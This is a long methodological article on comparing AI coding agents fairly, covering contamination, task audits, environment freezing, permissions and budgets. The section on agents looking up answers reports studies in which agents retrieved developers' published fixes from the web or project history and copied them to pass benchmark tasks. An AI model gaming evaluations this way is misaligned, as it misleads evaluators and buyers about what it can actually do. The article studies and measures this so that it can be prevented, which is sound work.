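Faults of this sort can increase the advantage an agent gets from contamination. An agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that an equally good agent fails, so the task becomes a test of memory. OpenAI found evidence that this was part of the reason models did better on tasks they had seen. Faults can also favour one agent's habits. If A usually writes complete solutions and B often stops early, low-coverage tests hide B's weakness.

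### Why broken and easy tasks hide a difference

Impossible tasks shrink the measured gap between agents because every agent fails them. Suppose that A solves 60% of solvable tasks and B solves 55%, and that 30% of the benchmark is impossible. A scores 0.7 × 60% = 42% and B scores 0.7 × 55% = 38.5%, so a true gap of 5 points shows up as 3.5.

In a paired comparison the impossible tasks add no noise, since both agents get the same result on them, but they provide no information either. If it would take 500 sound tasks to detect the gap, the evaluator needs 500/0.7, or about 714, in total, which is 1.43 times as many. The same factor comes out of the formula for sample size. Let s be the share of sound tasks, δ the average difference between the agents on those tasks, and σ² the variance of that difference. Over the whole set, the average difference is sδ and the variance is approximately sσ².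 The number of tasks needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average, which is

sσ²/(sδ)² = (1/s) × σ²/δ².

With s = 0.7, the factor 1/s is 1.43. An analysis that treats the two scores as independent would need about twice as many tasks in this example, because it counts the variation between possible and impossible tasks as noise.

Tasks that both agents always pass have the same effect. If 30% of the tasks are trivial instead of impossible, A scores 72% and B scores 68.5%, and the gap is again 3.5 points. Tasks they nearly always pass are almost as bad. Suppose A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1.5 times B's on every task. If B succeeds 50% of the time, A succeeds 60%, a gap of 10 points. If B succeeds 95% of the time, A succeeds 96.6%, and detecting that 1.6-point gap with one attempt per task takes about six times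 as many tasks.

The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro is already too easy for the best agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 642 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, failed only four. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in a simple harness scored 94.9%. Their overall scores were close because they were almost level on 591 of the tasks. On the other 51, a subset of hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30.

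The 31-point gap on the hard subset probably overstates the difference. Dan and colleagues chose the subset partly by taking tasks that at least two of five model families failed. Selecting tasks partly because an agent failed them makes its score on them too low. An evaluator who wants harder tasks should choose them using agents outside the comparison, or at least separate runs.

### Newly collected tasks

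The most obvious remedy for contamination is to collect tasks newer than the models. Badertdinov and colleagues built an automated pipeline that started from about 450,000 code changes linked to issues and used a language model to work out how to install each project. It then filtered the tasks by their tests, much as SWE-bench does. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, of which 294 formed the first SWE-rebench benchmark. The leaderboard marks any score that includes issues older than the model. By June 2026 it had 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The benchmark in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also adds new tasks continuously.

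Automation makes it easier to collect fresh tasks, but they still need an audit because some may be unsound. Badertdinov and colleagues used the human labels from SWE-bench Verified to train a model to predict whether a task's tests were fair. Its predictions matched the human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label.

There are also few fresh tasks at any one time. A fair comparison can use only tasks newer than both models' training cut-offs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists cut-offs as late as June 2026, and found no stated cut-off for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. The March 2026 batch that Chen and colleagues used had 110 tasks. With the task variation assumed in the previous section (D = 0.2), that many tasks give an interval of about 8 points on either side of the measured gap, even if rerunning a task always gives the same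 result.

### Private and rewritten tasks

A company can use its own code, which no outside model should have seen. The 179 codebase tasks in Arjmandi's collection came from four private projects. The contest problems had to be newer than 2 March 2026, 30 days after the latest cut-off among the main models. Arjmandi fixed the list of cut-offs before any scored run and put unique marker strings in the private tasks so that a leak into training data could be detected later.

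Private tasks have the same faults as public ones. Reviewers corrected 51 of the 179 prompts. Around 30 tasks still had tests that required exact internal names, and Arjmandi had not kept the labels needed to check whether this favoured one harness. Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks, so they have to trust the evaluator. The results may also apply only to that company's kind of code. Each run of a hosted model sends the tasks to the model's provider, so the evaluator should check that the terms of use forbid training on them.

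Rewriting keeps all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified available and lets an evaluator produce a new version for every run. However, each version needs testing, and running agents on it can take more computing. Chen and colleagues' agents read 2.4 to 3.6 times as much text on the rewritten tasks as on the originals. Rewriting also leaves faulty tests in place. In a comparison of two models, rewritten tasks are probably most useful as a second measurement. If model A leads on both the original and the rewritten tasks, its lead is less likely to come from memory of the originals.

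### Auditing before the results are known

Tasks from any source need to be checked. At a minimum, the developers' fix must pass the tests and an empty patch must fail them. These checks catch broken software and tests that check nothing, but they miss tests that reject every correct solution except the developers' own.

Dan and colleagues went much further with SWE-Bench Pro. Two automated audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, about two hours each. When the engineers changed an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. They removed 89 tasks and repaired 391, a total of 480, or 66%. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that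 the repairs do not address memorisation.

An audit that checks only one agent's failures can give that agent a false lead. Suppose that A and B are equally good and each solve 60 of 100 tasks. Twenty of the tasks have tests that reject some correct patches. A fails ten of these and B fails the other ten. If an auditor checks only the tasks that A failed and removes the ten faulty ones, A's score rises to 60 of 90 (67%) and B's falls to 50 of 90 (56%). The audit has created an 11-point gap between equally good agents, even though every task it removed was faulty.

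OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that its own model, o3, had failed. This was a reasonable way to judge the benchmark, but removing only those tasks would have given o3 an advantage. One of Dan and colleagues' two audits relied on failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find faults that affected those models. The other reduced this problem by examining every task without running an agent.

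Removing memorised tasks carries a similar risk. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened several benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its main scores. In a comparison, a screen based on one model would remove the tasks that model has memorised but keep those the other model has memorised.

Evaluators should write down the rules for removing a task before the first scored run. Reviewers who do not know how either agent did should then apply those rules to every task or to a random sample. If evaluators find a fault in a task later, they should remove it for both agents and report the result with and without it. The difference may be tiny. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and calculates that leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

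## Freezing the environment

Two agents can attempt the same well-checked tasks and still face different conditions, because every task depends on software, machines and services that change from week to week. Freezing the environment means fixing as many of these as possible before the first trial and recording the rest. The table lists what to fix and, in the last column, who controls each item when a company hosts the model on its own servers, as is usual with the strongest models.

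| Item | What to fix and record | Control with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Digest of each task's image | Evaluator |
| Dependencies | Exact version of every package, including downloads during a trial | Evaluator |
| Clock | Date and time zone that the tests see | Evaluator |
| Harness release | Version number, with automatic updates off | Evaluator, unless parts run on the maker's servers |
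| Model snapshot | Dated model name, or the weights of an open model | Evaluator picks the name; provider can withdraw it |
| Reasoning setting | Explicit level, never the default | Evaluator requests it; provider applies it |
| Serving provider | Company, interface and serving software | Evaluator picks the company; provider controls the rest |
| Processor and memory | Processor type, cores and memory limit | Evaluator for the task's machine; provider for the model's |
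| Time limits | Limit per command, per trial and for the tests | Evaluator, but the provider sets the model's speed |
| Parallel load | Number of trials at once, per machine and per account | Evaluator's own trials only, not other customers' |

### Images, packages and the clock

A container starts from an image, which is a stored copy of an operating system with the task's software installed. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as `python:3.11`, but the publisher can move the tag to a newer image at any time. A digest is a code computed from the image's contents, so any change to the image changes the digest. An evaluator who requests an image by its digest gets the same files every time.

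The digest does not cover anything that the task or the agent downloads during a trial. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 12 that had changed since release because they relied on outside packages, services or web pages. Such drift can also raise scores. In the task `overfull-hbox`, a broken build left the scorer without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

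To prevent drift, the evaluator can install exact package versions in the image and give the agents a private copy of the package repository as it stood on a fixed date. An agent that installs a package halfway through a trial then gets the same version as its rival. Pinning can also preserve faults. Epoch AI installs the packages specified in one fixed version of SWE-bench, and some of the 16 tasks it leaves out specify packages that do not work with the project's code. The best check is to rerun the reference solutions, because if one passed last week and fails today, something other than the agents has changed. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because language models that read through the tasks often missed drift.

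The clock also needs freezing, which is easy to forget. A container normally takes the time from the machine it runs on, so the date moves on even if every file stays the same. If a test uses a security certificate that expires at the end of December, a correct patch passes in December and fails in January, so an agent tested in January looks worse than one tested in December. Setting the clock back to the date of the original issue avoids this. But secure connections also check certificates against the clock, so a false date for the whole container may break the agent's connection to its model. The false date should apply only to commands that run the project's own code.

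### Harness releases

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) reports an average of 12 releases a week for the Codex harness and 18 for OpenCode. Most harnesses either update themselves or prompt the user to update, so a week-long comparison could involve a dozen versions of the same harness.

To measure the effect, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's harness, Qwen Code, with a single Qwen model on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 trials in total. The pass rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, while token use rose by more than 70% between the first nine releases and the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before, with the same 26% pass rate. The researchers excluded another release because a bug had disabled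 many of its tools.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the swings in pass rate to real changes in the harness, since the first and second runs gave similar results overall. But the two runs disagreed on 12.3% of task results, which is enough to produce large swings. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. The average variance is therefore about 0.0615. A release's score averages 100 attempts, so its standard deviation across reruns is √(0.0615/100), or 2.5 points. Among 35 equally good releases, the best and worst would typically be about 10 points apart. The observed gap of 16 points is more than chance would plausibly produce, so some releases probably differ, but two runs of 50 tasks are too few to identify most of them.

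An evaluator's own software needs version numbers for the same reason. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to its SWE-bench Verified set-up. In February 2026, it made a major upgrade to its harness, environments and token limits. The upgrade raised scores significantly, so Epoch AI retested the main models and now hides the older results by default.

### The model and its provider

A model's everyday name is often an alias that the maker can point to a newer version, so the record should give the dated snapshot. The same snapshot can perform differently depending on which company serves it. In an essay on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over four runs, every model's score differed between providers. Some providers refused requests because of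 rate limits, returned empty or incomplete replies, or cut replies off below the advertised length limit.

The model gpt-oss 120B performed equally well at all three reasoning levels on Amazon Bedrock because the reasoning setting was lost when requests passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers. An evaluator can catch this by checking that the number of reasoning tokens changes with the setting. Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem for comparisons because most involve new models.

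Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so the differences partly reflect reliability rather than answer quality. The tests did not include coding, but coding agents may be more exposed to such failures because they call the model many times in each trial. If 1% of calls fail and the harness does not retry them, about 39% of trials with 50 calls will have at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

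In the same essay, different prompts and sampling temperatures gave scores of 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. Changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on the same benchmark from using its newer interface to call a model. Epoch AI considers faults at the provider the biggest source of evaluation errors.

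An evaluator who runs an open model on a private server can freeze the weights, the serving software and the hardware. A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. InfoQ (2025) reported that three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Speed can also change. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, warns that its times reflect conditions on the day they were measured, because providers control later changes in speed.

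Hosted products also change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings during those weeks used a different configuration from the one sold in February. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation, and removed it four days later. The API was unaffected. Users could have avoided the change in effort by setting the level explicitly, but they would have had little chance of noticing the added instruction.

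### The same patches on four machines

The processor matters most when the score depends on speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined three benchmarks in which agents must make programs run faster. They tested the 740 reference patches, without any agents, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. All four types had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but the processors came from both Intel and AMD and dated from 2019 to 2025. A task stayed valid if, in all 12 replays, its patch met the benchmark's own rule for including tasks.

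| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Patch faster than the old code in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Valid in all 12 replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across replays | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf lost the largest share of its tasks, even though its measurements were the least noisy, because its patches had too little effect. When a patch changes the running time by 0.03% and replays vary by 1.4 points, the patch is almost as likely to look slower as faster in any one replay. It would look faster in all 12 replays about once in 4,000 times. A typical SWE-fficiency patch cuts the running time by more than half, so a variation of 2.4 points makes no difference. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf's patches show so little effect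 because the benchmark times the projects' existing tests, whereas the other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure speed.

GSO's low count is due more to its strict rule. Every selected test must run at least 1.2 times as fast as before (1.1 times in some cases), and one miss in 12 replays disqualifies the task. A task that meets the rule 90% of the time would pass 12 independent replays only 28% of the time, so some of the 63 tasks that dropped out are still useful. Only six of the 740 tasks failed to run properly in every replay, for reasons such as missing packages or an instruction that some processors lack.

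Differences between machines can also explain a small lead of one agent over another. To limit this problem when timing programs, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization (2026)* used a dedicated machine with fixed processor and memory limits and no other load. It also measured the programs' starting speeds three times before any agent ran and used the averages for all 1,755 trials.

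### Memory, time limits and parallel load

In bug-fixing tasks, where tests pass or fail, the machine affects scores mainly through limits on memory and time. Buchanan and colleagues found eight tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose environment or limits could make a correct solution fail. For the repaired version, they set the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. The AI company Z.ai had already raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 52.4% to 57.9% just by repairing the environments. One repair installed a package whose absence made Claude Code crash, and a fault like that can lower one product's score without affecting its rival's.

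A time limit can turn a slowdown into a failed task. If a trial normally takes 50 minutes and the limit is an hour, a 25% slowdown makes it time out. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) identified two causes of slowdowns in their Terminal-Bench logs. When many trials ran at once, the provider could not always keep up with the requests, and tasks on the same machine shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed. Removing the time and memory limits raised pass rates by about 5 to 10 points.

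Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its time and memory limits by running the tasks with far more of both than they needed, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. The benchmark's version numbers show which old results remain usable. A change in the first number, for example after a change to memory limits, means agents must be run again. A change in the second means existing runs only need to be rescored, and a change in the third leaves results as they are.

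### Spreading the remaining changes over both agents

Some conditions will change during the comparison whatever the evaluator does, so the trials should be scheduled to expose both agents to the changes equally. Suppose both agents use the same provider, and a fault on Wednesday lowers every agent's pass rate by four points for the rest of the week. If A runs on Monday and Tuesday and B on Thursday and Friday, the schedule alone shifts the gap by four points in A's favour. If half of each agent's trials run before the fault and half after, both lose two points overall and the gap stays the same.

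The evaluator shuffles the tasks and runs both agents on each one, immediately after each other and on the same machine. A coin toss decides which agent goes first. Both agents complete one run before either starts the next. A fixed order could favour one agent. If B always went second, for instance, it might benefit from files stored during A's trial. Each trial should also start from a clean container.

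Interleaving cannot correct a fault that affects only one agent. On 14 December 2025, a network error disrupted Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models for about 80 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). A comparison between Claude and GPT run at that time would have penalised only Claude. Spreading the trials over several days reduces the effect of such a fault, because 80 minutes is 11% of a 12-hour test but 2% of a three-day test.

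Repeating a reference configuration helps reveal such changes. *ClusterBench* (2026) does this for supercomputers, running fixed benchmarks every week and after maintenance, because drivers and hardware change even when the code does not. For coding agents, one reference could be an open model run in a pinned harness on the evaluator's own server. If its results change, the cause is probably the task machines or the downloads. A second reference, using a hosted model, would help detect changes at the provider.

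A small reference test can detect only large changes. With the 12.3% disagreement rate from the Qwen Code experiment, the difference between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0615/50), or 5 points. A change therefore has to be about 10 points to stand out. Anthropic's evaluations initially failed to reproduce the problems in Claude Code. Response times, error rates and tokens per trial are also worth tracking, since they may change noticeably even when the pass rate doesn't.

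### A rule for infrastructure failures

An infrastructure failure is a trial that ends for a reason unrelated to the agent's work, such as a provider outage or a crashed container. These failures can be common. In an analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues had to filter out about 27% of the original trials because of them.

Evaluators handle the failures differently. Gupta and colleagues count every one against the agent, because removing trials can inflate the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), another benchmark for speeding up programs, excludes trials interrupted by outside failures but scores those in which the agent caused the machine to run out of memory. Epoch AI makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score, except in extreme cases.

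Handling crashed trials differently for the two agents can create a false lead. Suppose A and B each attempt 100 tasks, crash on eight and solve 50. If the evaluator drops A's crashed trials but counts B's as failures, A scores 50 out of 92, or 54.3%, while B scores 50%, which gives A a lead of more than four points. This could easily happen by accident if A's harness reports crashes clearly and B's just returns an empty patch.

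Dropping interrupted trials for both agents can also mislead. Suppose agents A and B would each solve 50 of 100 tasks, but A works longer on hard ones. An outage interrupts ten of A's trials, all on tasks it would have failed, and none of B's. Without those ten, A scores 50 out of 90, or 56%, while B still scores 50%.

It is safer to repeat interrupted trials under a rule written before the first trial. The rule should list the error messages and exit codes that count as infrastructure failures, regardless of whether the agent solved the task. When a listed error ends a trial, the evaluator repeats the task with both agents from a clean start and replaces both earlier results. If listed errors also end three repeats, the task counts as failed for the agent whose trials were interrupted. Without a fixed list, an evaluator may be tempted to repeat only disappointing results. For example, an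 evaluator who suspects provider trouble might repeat ten of B's 50 failed tasks. With a 50% chance of success on each, B would gain five points on average.

The list of failures that justify repeating a trial should fit the claim. If the claim is about models, a provider's rate limit is an outside failure and the trial should be repeated. If it is about products, the trial should count as it stands, because customers face the same limits. In both cases, the evaluator should publish the number of infrastructure failures for each agent and recalculate the result twice, counting unfinished trials first as failures and then as successes. If A solves 50 of 100 tasks and eight more never finish, its score could be anywhere from 50% to 58%. A rival at 54% with no unfinished trials could be ahead or behind.

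## Giving both agents the same permissions and budgets

Two agents can work in identical containers and still have unequal chances, for instance if only one can search the web. They have permission parity if they run with the same privileges and can reach the same network addresses, read and change the same files, see the same project history and use the same programs. Neither should have to wait for approvals that the other does not need. The tools built into a harness, such as its file editor, may differ because they are part of what the comparison tests, but they should not give one agent access that the other lacks.

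Many harnesses require the user's approval before running a risky command, but in an automated test nobody is there to give it. One harness might wait until the time limit, while another might handle the missing response as a refusal and try something else. The simplest solution is to turn approvals off in both harnesses and rely on the container to limit any damage.

### Why matching settings is not enough

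Settings with similar names can do different things in different harnesses. Turning off a harness's web tool, for example, does not stop the agent from downloading a page with a shell command. A search tool that runs on the model provider's servers may keep working even when the container is offline, because its requests use the agent's permitted connection to the model. Liu and Han turned off Claude Code's web search as well as blocking network access. Blocking network access can also impair one harness more than another. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, so two of its tools failed offline until Liu and Han preinstalled it.

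Some harnesses have no setting to block actions the evaluator wants to forbid. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on commands that show a project's history. Where a harness could not block these commands, the evaluators searched the records afterwards and failed any successful trial that contained one. The agents were therefore under different rules, because a blocked agent could still solve the task another way, while an unblocked agent failed the task for a single command, even if it revealed nothing useful. A ban in the prompt is weaker still, because an agent that obeys it has less access than one that ignores it.

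Enforcing the limits outside the harness is safer, using operating-system and network controls that apply to every program the agent starts. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this and ran probes in each container before the agent started, to check that forbidden operations failed, that simple workarounds failed too, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, they replaced the container, so the fault never counted against an agent. Testing the permitted operations matters because a restriction that accidentally breaks one harness gives the other an unfair advantage.

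### Agents that look up the answer

When a task comes from an old bug in a public project, the developers' fix is on the web and sometimes in the project history inside the container. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents retrieve this fix. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5.

An auditor model read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro trials by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning level. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the trial passed. In 57% of the trials, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's later history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful trials.

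Jain then repeated the benchmark with both routes closed. The new setup replaced the project's history with a single snapshot until scoring and blocked network access except for downloads from approved package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than one point. If each score comes from one run of the 731 tasks, the two large drops each have a margin of error of four to five points, so chance cannot explain them.

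The audit and the rerun give very different estimates of how much Opus 4.8 depended on the published fixes. Retrieved fixes account for 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but closing the routes to them lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without help. Reading the records is a good way to discover the problem, but a fair score requires a rerun, because counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have given the model 32%, far below the 73.0% it scored when it had to work alone.

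If closing the routes lowers two agents' scores by different amounts, the gap between them changes. The new gap equals the original gap minus the difference between the two drops. For Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, the gap grows from 12.4 points to 12.4 − (14.1 − 20.7) = 19.0 points. The table adds a second comparison from Jain and one from Gupta and colleagues, who had already disabled the internet and removed only the later project history.

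| Comparison | Source | Gap with open access | Gap with access closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 minus Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | Jain | +12.4 | +19.0 |
| Composer 2.5 minus Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | Jain | +2.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next minus GPT-5.2, SWE-bench Pro | Gupta and colleagues | +1.3 | −12.5 |

The first gap widened by 6.6 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 13 if the four scores are independent single runs. In the second comparison, Composer's small lead became a deficit, but Jain gives no intervals. The third result is the clearest, because Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points without the later history while GPT-5.2 lost 0.6, and the intervals on Gupta and colleagues' scores are under two points either way.

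Opus 4.6's score barely changed in Jain's test of SWE-bench Pro but fell 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' test, where only the history changed. The two tests used different harnesses and prompts, and prompts can have a large effect. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer under a prompt to keep working without stopping. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project history, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Evaluators therefore have no standard correction for each model to subtract from an open-access score.

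Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5 through its editor at $0.50 per million input tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which runs against that interest. But Jain also recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench, so the company benefits if buyers stop trusting the public ones.

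Liu and Han found the same behaviour in early runs with network access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched a fix passed 96% of the time, and those that never used the network passed 71%. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked web access at the network level instead of relying on a ban in the prompt. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared five configurations with and without network access on tasks taken from public game projects. Four retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with network access.

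Two agents with the same open network access have the same permissions, but if one usually looks up the answer and the other does not, the result is weak evidence of which is better at fixing bugs. To compare bug-fixing ability, the evaluator should prevent both agents from looking up the answer. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for bugs as well as fix them, withholds the internet and the project history from every agent.

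### What stricter permissions do to scores

Davidovich and colleagues tested how much access restrictions like those in a company affect coding agents. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times at each of three access levels. At the open level, agents had administrator rights and an unrestricted network. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strict level also limited the network to a fixed list of developer sites and made most of the file system read-only. The table shows pass rates for five of the agents and the change in cost from the open level to the strict one.

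| Agent | Open | No administrator rights | Strict | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |

All 12 agents scored lower and cost more at the strict level. Grok 4.5's pass rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by far the most. Sonnet 5's pass rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 grew from 1.5 points to 8.2. That 6.7-point change is about two standard errors, judging by the spread of the three runs. With 66 possible pairs of agents, some pair would probably show a change that large by chance, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than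 any particular ranking. Accomplish AI employs the researchers and funded the experiment.

Part of the loss came from the tasks and scorers. Seven tasks were impossible at the strict level, for example because the instructions required installing a program in a protected location. Without them, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Five scorers were wrongly written as if every agent had administrator rights, typically checking for a program only where an administrator could have installed it. Davidovich and colleagues broadened these checks and applied the new versions at every level. At the strict level, the pass rate rose from 0% to 80.6% on a task involving the SQLite database and from 0% to 19.4% on another. It did not change on the other three. The table uses the original scorers, and the two corrections that raised pass rates would add about 1.1 points to the average agent's strict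 score.

Evaluators cannot equalise the safety filters that providers apply to their own models. These filters affected 98 trials in the experiment. Codex retried after a refusal and often recovered, but in Claude Code a refusal ended the trial. Anthropic's system also rerouted 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. At the open level, refusals lowered no agent's score by more than 2.2 points. As with rate limits, evaluators should include these trials when making a claim about products. For a claim about models, they should report how many trials the filters affected.

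### Why budgets cannot be equal in every respect

Restricted agents also need larger budgets. Davidovich and colleagues compared successful trials by the same agent on the same task and found that those at the strict level took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. A time limit that suits an open network may therefore be too short for a closed one.

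A budget can limit steps (calls to the model), tokens, time or money. Equalising one usually makes the others unequal, because the cost of a trial is

steps × tokens per step × price per token,

and agents differ in both tokens per step and price. Suppose agent A uses 20,000 tokens per step at $2 per million, and agent B uses 5,000 at $8 per million. Each step costs either agent four cents, so 100 steps cost $4, but A uses two million tokens and B half a million. If the evaluator caps both at half a million tokens, A gets only 25 steps and $1 worth of work. Time adds another difference, since some models respond faster than others.

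*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Vesper, a system built on coding agents, with OpenEvolve, which makes separate calls to a model. With equal token budgets, Vesper cost about 3.7 times as much, because its tokens cost $9.77 per million and OpenEvolve's cost $2.68. Vesper still did better in a second comparison, where OpenEvolve had 146 million tokens, enough to match Vesper's spending of about $392. A lead that holds under both equal tokens and equal spending is more convincing than one tested with equal tokens alone.

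Even a single budget measure needs a careful definition. Liu and Han capped three harnesses at 300 steps, using a different setting in each. The cap covered only the main conversation, so calls by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) did not count toward it. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) notes that two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in cost because stored input (text the model has recently processed) is discounted. Evaluators should therefore log new input, stored input and output separately.

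*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens, local tests and elapsed time against a single budget of credits. This sets one common limit, but which agent wins then partly depends on how many credits a second or a token uses.

### Equal caps, native settings and cost curves

An equal cap supports a claim about what agents can do with limited resources, such as "A solves more tasks than B within one hour". A generous cap may have no effect. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, each session had a two-hour limit, and the nine configurations used only 6% to 15% of it on average.

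A tight cap can determine how agents rank. Liu and Han took finished trials of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses and counted as failures all those that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. The harnesses had been practically tied at 82.7% to 82.9%, but with the cap Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Claude Code typically used the fewest tokens and mini-SWE-agent the most. A cap imposed during the trials might have less effect, because an agent that knows about the limit can try to use fewer tokens. Gupta and colleagues found a smaller effect from the time and memory limits of Terminal-Bench 2. With the limits, GPT-5.2-codex scored 68.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.7%. Without them, GPT-5.2-codex scored 73.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 74.6%, although each of the four scores has an interval of at least four points either way.

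Testing each agent with its native settings, the limits its maker ships, supports a claim about what a buyer gets, provided the evaluator reports time and cost beside the pass rate. It does not show which agent makes better use of the same resources. If the limits differ for some other reason, the evaluator can test whether the difference affected the results. On one set of hard tasks, Liu and Han first allowed OpenCode 96 minutes per trial and Claude Code ten hours, and 12 OpenCode trials ran out of time over two runs. When they gave OpenCode ten hours as well, no trials ran out of time, but it solved only one more task, 32 of 89 instead of 31.

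A curve of score against cost supports the most detailed claim, for example that A is better below $2 per task and B above it. The evaluator runs each agent at several caps or reasoning levels and plots the pass rate against the average cost. Permissions affect the shape of the curve. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest reasoning level added 11.7 points when the agent had open access and could look up the answers, but only 7.7 points, about a third less, when access was closed.

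Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared four agents at different token budgets on 14 open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster. The agents could submit solutions repeatedly and receive a score for each. Each agent had five sessions per task, with up to 100 million tokens per session. The researchers recorded the best solution so far at each budget, compared these solutions within each task, and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They computed uncertainty intervals by resampling whole sessions, because results at different budgets within one session are not independent.

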